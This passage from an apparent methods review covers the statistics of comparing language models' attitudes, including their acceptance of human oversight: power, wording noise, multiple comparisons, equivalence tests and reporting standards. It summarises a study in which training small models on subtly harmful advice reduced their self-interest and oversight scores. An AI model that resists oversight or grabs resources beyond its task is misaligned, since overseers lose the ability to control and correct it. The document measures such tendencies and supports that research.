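*n* = 7.85 × (question variance + run variance/*R*)/*δ*²

The run variance is the sum of the two models' run variances. In one of Miller's examples, the models' scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a correlation of 0.5 and contain no sampling noise. Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. In another example, with 198 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten.

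In the oversight example, the question variance is 0.64 and the run variance is 0.50. With five runs per question, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.54 for 20 questions, and a sample size of 65 questions to detect a true gap of 0.30. But the formula leaves out wording noise. If the choice of wording typically moves the gap by 0.15, a study with 65 questions in one wording has about 37% power instead of 80%.

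Suppose instead that each question appears once, in one of *W* wordings. The variance of the gap is then 0.0225/*W* + 1.14/*n*, where 1.14 is the sum of the other variance components (0.48 + 0.16 + 0.50). The number of questions needed for 80% power becomes

*n* = 1.14/(*δ*²/7.85 − 0.0225/*W*)

| Wordings | Questions needed to detect a true gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
| 2 | about 5,300 |
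| 3 | 288 |
| 5 | 164 |
| 10 | 124 |
| 20 | 111 |

With one wording, a comparison could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 0.42 (2.80 × 0.15), however many questions it used. The original design has about 23% power to detect a true gap of 0.30, and its minimum detectable difference is 0.68. With 100 questions over five wordings, power for the same gap rises to about 66% and the minimum detectable difference falls to 0.35.

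These figures overstate power because they assume the researchers already know the standard error. If they estimate it from the average gap under each wording, they need a multiplier larger than 1.96. Power then falls from 66% to about 44% with five wordings, and from 80% to about 70% with ten. Spreading the same 124 questions over 20 wordings would bring power back to about 80%.

A design can still detect gaps smaller than its minimum detectable difference, but less often, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. For questions with two possible scores, the paper gives this minimum as 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of questions on which the models differ and *n* is the number of questions. The formula also suits agree/disagree questionnaires. With 100 statements, the minimum is about 12.5 percentage points if two models differ on 20% of them, and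 about 9 if they differ on 10%.

Claims about a single question need many more runs than most studies collect. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) calculated power for audits of which brands language models recommend. With five runs per model and question, the chance of detecting even a large difference on one question was 15–23%, and reaching 80% power required 15 to 25 runs.

### Significant results from weak studies

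Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In the original design, a gap has to exceed 0.48 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.30, every significant result in A's favour therefore overstates it by a factor of at least 1.6. Researchers who publish only significant results would never report a gap close to the true one.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference. The *wrong-sign rate*, which they call the Type S error rate, is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Both depend only on how many standard errors the true difference lies from zero. The table shows both measures for three designs.

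| Design | True gap | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong-sign rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 1 wording, 5 runs | 0.30 | 23% | 2.1 | 0.3% |
| 20 questions, 1 wording, 5 runs | 0.10 | 7% | 5.8 | 13% |
| 100 questions over 5 wordings | 0.30 | 66% | 1.2 | under 0.1% |
| 100 questions over 5 wordings | 0.10 | 12% | 3.1 | 2% |
| 124 questions over 10 wordings | 0.30 | 80% | 1.1 | under 0.1% |
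| 124 questions over 10 wordings | 0.10 | 15% | 2.7 | 1% |

According to Gelman and Carlin, statistically significant results start to seriously exaggerate effects when power is below 50%, and often have the wrong sign when it is below 10%. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, a significant difference of 8 percentage points. Other research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

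The calculation needs a plausible true difference from outside the study. Using the study's own estimate would be circular, because a significant estimate from a low-powered study is likely to be too large. For language models, researchers could use the differences that larger studies found on similar questions, or repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues criticize both measures in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*. They argue that researchers should instead test whether a difference exceeds some minimum size, and report either the smallest estimate that could have been significant or an estimate corrected for selection. Gelman, replying to Lakens's 2025 blog post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, defended the measures as a way to understand what happens when researchers select results by significance. The disagreement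 matters little for planning a small comparison. Printing the 0.48 threshold warns readers without requiring a guess about the true gap, while the exaggeration ratio shows how much significant estimates would overstate the gap, on average, if it were really 0.30 or 0.10. Gelman also advises students to always run a simulation study before collecting data.

### Measured noise in a study of 30 questions

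Kaplan measured the smallest change in attitudes that a study of moderate size can detect. The study tested whether training on harmful advice changes how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then asked each version 30 questions about self-interest (whether it turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require) and 30 about oversight, each in six paraphrases, and gave it 35 harmful requests in one wording each.

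When Kaplan compared each of the 40 versions and configurations with itself, the 95% confidence interval should have excluded zero about 5% of the time. It excluded zero twice on self-interest, once on oversight and never on harmful requests. Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating each reply as independent would have understated the variance by up to a factor of three.

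The table shows the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points of desired answers, for three comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no change.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% against 0% harmful training | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% against 0% harmful training | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% harmful training against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

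For the two sets of 30 questions, the smallest shift the design could detect was thus about 3 to 11 points, depending largely on how close a model was to the top of the scale, where answers vary little from run to run. Qwen gave the desired answer on self-interest about 95% of the time when it reasoned first and 85% when it did not, while Llama gave it about 63% of the time. Detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions.

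The AI judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons of single replies, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. But Kaplan compared versions of the same model. The gap between two unrelated models would probably vary more from question to question, so the same questions might detect only larger gaps. Testing each version against itself also misses some noise. Readings of the original Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which could matter when researchers test two models months apart.

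Kaplan's study also contains an example of exaggeration. In a preliminary run of 47 questions covering seven tendencies, training on harmful advice alone appeared to lower Qwen's self-interest score by about 18 points (95% interval 7 to 30) and its oversight score by about 16. Kaplan chose these two tendencies for the main study because they had moved most, and wrote new questions for both. With these, the self-interest shift shrank to 12 points (interval 8 to 17), and the oversight shift shrank to under 3 points and was not reliable.

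The two estimates were compatible, so the drop from 18 to 12 points could be chance, but some shrinkage was likely. The width of the preliminary interval implies a standard error of about 6 points. If the true shift was 12 points, significant results from such a noisy run would average about 16, even before accounting for choosing the largest shifts out of seven. The final estimate avoided that selection effect because it used new questions and new data.

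Comparing models on very rare behaviours requires far more data. By Kaplan's calculation, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Thousands of replies to only eight questions would not be enough.

### Ten models and five attitudes

Suppose researchers compare ten models on five attitudes. Ten models form 45 pairs, so there are 225 possible tests. If no two models truly differed, about 11 of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

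Testing only the most striking pair does not avoid the problem, because the researchers chose that pair after seeing all the scores. Among ten identical models, the highest and lowest averages differ by about 3.1 standard errors of a single model's average. The standard error of a difference between two models is √2 times as large, so this gap is about 2.2 standard errors of a difference. In the original oversight design, that is 0.53 points between the top and bottom models, due entirely to chance. An ordinary test of that pair would be significant in roughly 60% of such studies.

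*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer than that number, and so on until a P value exceeds its limit. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among significant results. Each P value's limit is 0.05 times its rank, counting from the smallest, divided by the number of tests. The method accepts every result up to the largest P value that meets its limit. In the table, two invented models differ on five attitudes.

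| Attitude | P value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Privacy | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Environment | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Free speech | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Trade | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four differences are significant. Three remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and two after Holm. Holm suits a study whose main conclusion depends on particular differences. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a first search, where a few false positives do little harm because a second study will test them.

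Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce power. With 225 tests, Holm's method compares the smallest P value with a threshold of 0.0002, and the minimum detectable difference rises from 2.80 to about 4.5 standard errors. For the design with 124 questions and ten wordings, the smallest detectable gap rises from 0.30 to 0.49. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report a similar loss in their study of models that imitated employees, where correcting for all pairs of 37 models raised the minimum detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Researchers who choose one or two comparisons in advance avoid most of this loss.

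The correction should cover every comparison that could have become a finding, including those that researchers leave out of the article. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes free software for such statistical tests, reanalysed nine models' published scores on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. All eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking would have been significant without correction. Three of them, between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models. Chandrahas had only total scores and could not compare the models' answers question by question. A paired analysis of those answers might have separated more of the neighbours.

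Large differences easily survive correction for multiple testing. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a study of models imitating survey respondents, tested Claude Sonnet for stereotyped answers on many combinations of question and social group. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction did not change the number of significant results, which was 32 of 32 in one survey and 10 of 12 in another. A stricter significance threshold offers some protection when researchers have not corrected their results. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports more than 30 uncorrected tests on simulated societies and advises readers to rely only on P values below 0.001.

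*Shrinkage* deals with many comparisons by changing the estimates instead of the threshold. A multilevel model, which analyses all the language models together, pulls each one's score towards the overall average. It multiplies the distance from that average by

true variance between models/(true variance between models + noise variance)

In the original oversight design, the standard error of a gap is 0.244, which corresponds to noise of about 0.17 in each model's score, excluding noise that the models share. Suppose the scores of ten models have a standard deviation of 0.25. About 0.03 of their variance of 0.0625 is noise, so the multiplier is about 0.52 and a gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.16. If the scores varied no more than noise alone would produce, the multiplier would be zero and all ten models would get the same estimate.

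Gelman argues that multiple comparisons cause much less trouble in multilevel models, because shrinkage pulls towards the average the extreme scores that would otherwise become false findings. With only ten language models, though, the estimate of how much their true scores vary is uncertain. The method also assumes that the language models resemble draws from one population, so it may pull a genuinely unusual one too far towards the rest.

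### "Not significant" does not mean "the same"

A study with 23% power for a gap of 0.30 would miss that gap about three times out of four, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Almost all of those articles based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

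No finite study can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an *equivalence test* can show that it is too small to matter. Researchers first choose bounds, for example −0.30 and +0.30. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the true gap is above the lower bound and the other of whether it is below the upper bound. If both are significant at 5%, the models are equivalent within those bounds. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, lies inside them. Together with an ordinary significance test, there are four possible outcomes:

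| Observed gap | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion with bounds of ±0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.21 | −0.15 to 0.25 | equivalent, no difference detected |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.65 | different, not equivalent |
| 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.22 | different, but by too little to matter |
| 0.05 | 0.244 | −0.35 to 0.45 | −0.43 to 0.53 | undetermined |

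The first and last studies observed the same gap, but only the first can claim that the models are alike.

The bounds need a reason that does not depend on the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight high-scoring models on 62 questions and set bounds of ±5 percentage points in advance, because those models differed from the next group by 30 to 48 points. When researchers have no such reason, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their study has enough power to examine. In a small study, this can make the bounds too wide. The original oversight design would get bounds of about ±0.71 points on a five-point scale, and few readers would call two models alike if they might differ by that much.

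Researchers can also report the narrowest bounds their data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, but only to show which effects the data exclude, because nobody had chosen the bounds beforehand. In Kaplan's study, two non-significant results had very different bounds. Qwen with reasoning scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest after 75% harmful training than after harmless training, and the data excluded a difference of more than 2.9 points either way. Llama scored 2.2 points lower after harmless training than before it, but the true difference could have been as large as 8.6 points.

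Even the narrow bound applied only to the settings Kaplan tested. When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, the version with 75% harmful training scored 30 points lower than the one with harmless training. Two models that are equivalent in one configuration can therefore differ widely in another.

Equivalence tests usually need somewhat more data than tests to detect a difference as large as the equivalence bound. If the true gap is zero, 80% power requires a standard error no larger than the bound divided by 2.93. With ten wordings and bounds of ±0.30, that takes 139 questions, compared with 124 to detect a gap of 0.30. Bounds of ±0.15 would take about 760 questions, even with 20 wordings.

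Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to cost less to run, performs as well as the original. None had stated bounds in advance. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 percentage points apart, but on about 18% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Models A and B could likewise have the same average score on oversight while differing in opposite directions on shutdown and audits, so testing a claim that they hold the same attitude also requires comparing their answers to individual questions.

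Showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would have taken about 3,800 problems, not the 2,730 that Singh calculated. Singh's formula uses 0.84 where Lakens's uses 1.28, which allows for an estimate missing either bound. With 2,730 problems, the study would have only about 60% power.

### Simulating power for ordinal answers

The formulas so far treat answers from 1 to 5 as ordinary numbers, which can mislead researchers who expect a certain shift in the underlying attitude. In the ordered-probit example, detecting the latent difference of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 70 independent answers per model on the first statement and 120 on the milder one, where the gap in points was smaller.

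*A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) points to two ready-made R functions for simple cases, popower and posamsize. According to the University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data*, researchers supply the expected share of answers in each category for one group and an odds ratio that describes how much the other group differs. These functions treat every answer as independent, so they overstate the power of a study with repeated questions.

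Simulation can include the whole design. For two models and a 1–5 scale, it works as follows:

1. Choose cut-points that reproduce the answers from a pilot, and choose a true latent gap that would be worth detecting.
2. Draw random values for each question: one for how readily both models agree with it, and one for how far the gap on that question departs from the average gap. Draw a similar shift in the gap for each wording, and for each combination of question and wording.
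3. Add these values to each model's latent average, calculate the probability of every category and draw the planned number of runs.
4. Analyse the invented answers exactly as the study will analyse the real ones, including any correction for multiple comparisons.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of repetitions with a significant result is the power.
6. Set the true gap to zero and run everything again. About 5% of the results should be significant. If many more are, the planned analysis leaves out a source of noise.

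With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers can then change the number of questions or wordings and see how each change affects power.

*The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of whether repetition makes statements seem truer, followed this approach with people. The researchers fitted an ordinal mixed model to data from an earlier experiment, let the effects vary between participants and between statements, and simulated new data from the fitted model. In *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) explain how to use such simulations to choose the number of participants or stimuli (here, questions). The materials in *Simulating ordinal data* also cover groups whose latent scores differ in spread, as language models' scores often do.

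Simulation is especially useful when a study has few wordings or topics. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which had only 12 independent groups of observations, estimated power with simulations that used the same analysis as the study itself. The standard power formulas assume independent errors and would have substantially overstated the power. For one group of effects, even the largest size tried, ten standard errors, did not reach 80% power.

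## How to report effect sizes and uncertainty

Readers can't tell from a headline such as "A is more favourable to oversight than B" whether the difference is large, small or due to chance. Researchers and public bodies have published advice on what to report when comparing language models. Most of it concerns tests with right and wrong answers, so it needs some additions for studies of attitudes.

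### What existing guidance asks for

Miller proposes two tables. The first gives each model's score, with its standard error in parentheses underneath. It also gives the number of questions and, if the questions come in groups, the number of groups. The second has a row for each comparison, with the difference in scores, its paired standard error, its 95% confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores across questions.

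In Miller's invented example, a model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 percentage points on a mathematics test, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Dreadnought leads on the other two tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, but both of those intervals include zero. Without the intervals, Dreadnought would look like the better model because it wins two tests out of three.

The correlation lets readers check the paired standard error. If *a* and *b* are the two models' separate standard errors,

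paired standard error = √(*a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* × correlation)

In the oversight example, each model's average has a standard error of 0.20 and the correlation between their question averages is 0.54, so the standard error of the difference is 0.19.

The software that Chandrahas describes reports a comparison in one line, with the difference, the 95% interval, the P value and the number of questions. The line omits the number of instruction wordings. A study that asked 100 questions under a single instruction would therefore look as reliable as one that spread them over ten instructions, although only the second can average out the effect of an instruction's wording.

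NIST has drafted broader guidance, AI 800-2, on automated tests. It released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's list of AI news showed no final version on 5 December 2026.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation, the randomness of each answer and the choice of test questions. The draft also warns that prompt format can add variation that the statistical analysis may miss, but it doesn't require researchers to include this variation in the interval.

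The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further by having evaluators run every task several times, try equivalent prompts and report how much results vary between runs. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that AI agents often handled technical faults but could fail when someone reworded an instruction.

When agents perform tasks, variation between runs is a reliability problem, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on any given attempt. Variation in attitudes isn't a fault, but readers need to see the spread of answers as well as the average. A model that always answers 3 has the same average as one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half.

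*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which covers nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals, run several trials of each question, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of questions, and record the model version, provider and settings. But it excludes tests of how likely models are to respond in certain ways, which is what attitude studies measure, and it does not cover how to interpret results.

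Some of its advice would also be wrong for attitudes. The Network allows evaluators to adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. An opinion has no best performance, so both models should receive the same prompts.

Academic guidelines cover settings and prompts in more detail. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to report the model's name and version, the date of the study and every setting they can see, including those of any AI judge. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 89 people. Of these, 82% stressed the exact model version, and the most frequent complaint in the written comments was missing prompts.

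*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) asks researchers to explain how they arrived at the final prompt, what they changed and how those changes affected the output. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that the Political Compass exaggerated the political bias of models such as GPT-3.5, and recommends using questions from well-documented surveys such as the World Values Survey, along with open-ended answers.

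Behavioural scientists also have a checklist, GUIDE-LLM. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a study of ten models, includes a completed copy and reports settings with unusual care. The researchers requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but two OpenAI models accepted only 1.0, and the documentation for Kimi K2.5 listed a fixed value. The service they used to access the models did not report the temperature it applied. They therefore call 0.5 the requested temperature and name the three models that may have run at a different one.

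### What developers publish

Developers usually publish a new model's test results in an announcement or a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks. More of these results now include error bars, but many of the bars have no clear label. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes several examples. DeepMind gave a mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus one standard error, and Scale AI's leaderboard called its margin only a "range". Arawjo found only one organisation, the evaluator METR, that drew 95% intervals and labelled them clearly, though the bars were so faint that readers could easily miss them.

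Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Readers can't tell from this label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the method resampled only repeated attempts at the same problems, the bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems.

Arawjo's survey is informal, but a much larger one had similar results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each was reported with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure.

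Developers' own reports were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result for the same model and test, the outside reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports included none. Some of the missing details may be in documents that the database did not capture. The omissions matter because, when several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 52% of cases.

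These findings concern benchmark results in general, but unlabelled error bars would make an attitude comparison at least as hard to read. The bar on A's lead over B could extend 0.07 points to either side if it showed one standard error from sampling noise alone, or 0.48 points if it showed a 95% interval that accounted for every source of noise.

### Standard errors or confidence intervals

Miller recommends reporting standard errors because readers can combine them to test the difference between two teams' scores, even if the teams used different questions. Arawjo objects to using standard errors as error bars. A bar extending one standard error either side of the score contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does.

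Error bars are a poor way to judge a difference by eye, whether they show one standard error or a 95% interval. Suppose two models answered separate questions and have equal standard errors. If their one-standard-error bars just touch, the P value for the difference is about 0.16. If their 95% intervals just touch, it is about 0.006. Readers who treat touching bars as the borderline of significance would be too easily convinced by standard-error bars and too cautious with 95% intervals.

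When both models answer the same questions, their separate bars are even less informative because they leave out the correlation between the models. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.54, the paired standard error of A's lead would be 0.09. The lead would then be significant for questions in this wording, even though the models' 95% intervals would overlap widely. Plotting the difference with its interval is better.

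Another reason for small studies to print the interval is that readers who see only a standard error will usually double it. For 100 questions over five wordings, doubling would give a margin of about 0.25 points instead of the correct 0.35. Researchers can add the standard error in parentheses for anyone who wants to combine studies.

Arawjo also proposes bars that fade out beyond the 95% limits. In experiments Arawjo cites, people drew more accurate conclusions from charts with gradual edges, perhaps because a hard edge encourages them to treat every value as either inside or outside the limits.

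### Bayesian or classical intervals

The Network accepts both kinds of interval, and for large datasets they usually agree. The choice matters more in small studies, where Bowyer and colleagues found the usual classical intervals too narrow.

A Bayesian analysis also lets researchers report the probability that A's true average is higher than B's, which many readers want to know. If researchers start by treating every true difference as equally plausible, that probability is about 89%, and the interval for A's lead is the same as the classical one, from −0.18 to 0.78.

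That probability and the estimated lead both depend on the starting assumption, or prior. Suppose the researchers expect most differences between models to be small and use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimated lead then falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.50, and the probability that A is higher drops to 81%. The direction of the difference is uncertain in both analyses.

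A classical interval is a reasonable default when a study has at least ten wordings and varied answers, because readers don't have to evaluate a prior. With fewer wordings or nearly constant answers, a Bayesian interval is often better if the researchers state their prior and show the result under at least one other prior.

### Raw or standardised differences

Standardised differences help researchers combine studies that used different scales, but their size depends on which standard deviation the researchers divide by. A's lead is a medium effect (0.60) when divided by the standard deviation between runs, but a small one (0.35) when divided by the standard deviation of the gap across questions, which is 0.86 points.

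The raw difference avoids this problem. Researchers can also express it as a percentage of the scale's range, to compare it with results from other scales. If they add a standardised difference, they should say which standard deviation they used. Anyone with the individual answers can calculate the other versions.

### Preregistration or a full account

A researcher who tries several wordings and reports only the most striking result can find a difference where none exists. Suppose A and B do not differ, and the researcher asks the same 20 questions in five wordings, with five runs of each. Choosing the wording most favourable to A would give A a lead of about 0.22 points on average.

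Preregistration means writing down the questions, prompts and analysis before collecting data. The Network considers this best practice, including review and approval of the plan and a draft of the report. Preregistration gives less protection in this field than in surveys of people, because researchers can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon, look at the results and only then register a plan.

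Researchers can instead report everything they tried. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* calls a list of every attempted prompt unrealistic and recommends describing the process instead. It acknowledges that this does not prevent people from searching for a favourable prompt. Automatic logs with the date and purpose of each run are more convincing, because a description depends on what researchers remember and choose to mention.

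The two methods work best together. Researchers can register the main comparison and log everything else. They can also develop their prompts on questions left out of the final analysis. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, but that would leave only four to six questions from a 20-question questionnaire for the result. An attitude study has no performance to optimise, so it needs only a few spare questions to find faults in the prompts.

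If researchers can justify several analyses, such as different ways of treating refusals, they should name the main one in advance and report the results of the others beside it, because registering an analysis does not show that it is the right one.

### A minimum standard

The table lists ten things that every comparison of attitudes should report. "Published" marks advice from existing guidance or methods papers. "Synthesis" marks additions that follow from the evidence on noise in attitude studies.

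| What to report | Why readers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | A provider may change a model or its servers without changing the model's name | Published: *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* |
| System prompt, temperature and reasoning setting | Each can change the average answer | Published: International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
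| Separate counts of questions, wordings and runs | 100 answers may cover 100 questions or only one | Published for questions (Miller) and runs (the Network); synthesis for wordings |
| Every wording in full | Readers can check whether the paraphrases mean the same | Published for exact prompts (*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*); synthesis for the full set |
| Scoring rule and each model's refusals | Either can change which model scores higher | Published: the Network for scoring, Kashif and colleagues for refusals |
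| Raw difference in scale points with a 95% interval | It gives the size and precision of the result in the units of the questionnaire | Published: Miller for the interval; synthesis for scale points |
| Sources of noise that the interval covers | An interval for these questions may exclude zero when one for the whole theme does not | Synthesis, extending the advice of Keller and colleagues to state what a score measures |
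| Minimum detectable difference | It shows which differences the study could easily have missed | Published as a planning tool (Miller); synthesis as part of the result |
| Number of comparisons made | The more comparisons, the more false positives | Published as part of a correction (Chandrahas); synthesis as a separate entry |
| Every individual answer | Others can rescore the answers and repeat the analysis | Published: NIST's draft, as described by Princeton University, for question-level results and transcripts |

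Researchers should report the temperature they requested and, if they know it, the temperature the provider applied. They should also say if the provider hides its system prompt or uses a fixed temperature. If they used an AI judge, they should report its version, its instructions, and how well its scores matched human ratings.

Refusals and unusable replies reduce the number of answers behind an average, so *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends reporting denominators. For example, readers can tell from "3.50, from 75 of 100 answers" that a quarter of the answers are missing, but not from "3.50" alone.

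If researchers publish all their questions, developers may later train models on them, deliberately or by accident. The Network suggests keeping test questions private to reduce this risk. But for a small attitude study, publishing them is usually better, because readers can't judge a paraphrase they haven't seen. Researchers who repeat the study later can write new questions on the same topics, which would also test whether the result extends beyond the original set.

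Researchers may ignore a checklist of ten entries. Reuel and colleagues note that forms evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work and have not caught on widely. The checklist takes little extra work if the software that sends the questions saves the version, date, settings, prompt and reply for every run. The remaining entries fit into a paragraph and a small table.

### Rewriting the headline

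A correct report of the comparison between A and B could read as follows. The data, version names, dates and other details are invented.

> Model A scored higher than model B on acceptance of human oversight, but the difference could be due to chance. We scored answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and A averaged 3.80 and B 3.50, a difference of 0.30 points (95% interval −0.18 to 0.78). We tested versions A-1 and B-1 on 2–3 March 2026, with no system prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and reasoning switched off. Each model answered 20 questions five times each, in one wording, and neither refused any. The interval covers variation between runs, questions and wordings. We estimated the effect of wording from a pilot with ten questions in four wordings, because the main study used only one. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.68 points, so it could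 easily have missed a smaller one, and the result does not show that the models are alike. We planned this comparison in advance and made no others. The data file contains every answer and all prompts, including those from the pilot.

The accompanying table shows how the uncertainty depends on the claim:

| Claim about | Noise included | A − B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 20 questions in this wording | Runs | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
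| Similar questions in this wording | Runs and questions | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| Similar questions in equivalent wordings | Runs, questions and wordings | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.78 |

The original headline is about oversight in general, so it has to rely on the last row.

That interval is probably somewhat too narrow because it was calculated as if the rough estimate from the pilot's four wordings were exact. If a change of wording typically moved the gap by 0.25 points instead of 0.15, the interval would run from −0.32 to 0.92. The conclusion would be the same here, but researchers should report both intervals when a different estimate would change the conclusion.

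If they had found the same lead with 100 questions spread evenly over ten wordings, the opening sentence could read: "Model A was more accepting of human oversight than model B, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.04 to 0.56)."
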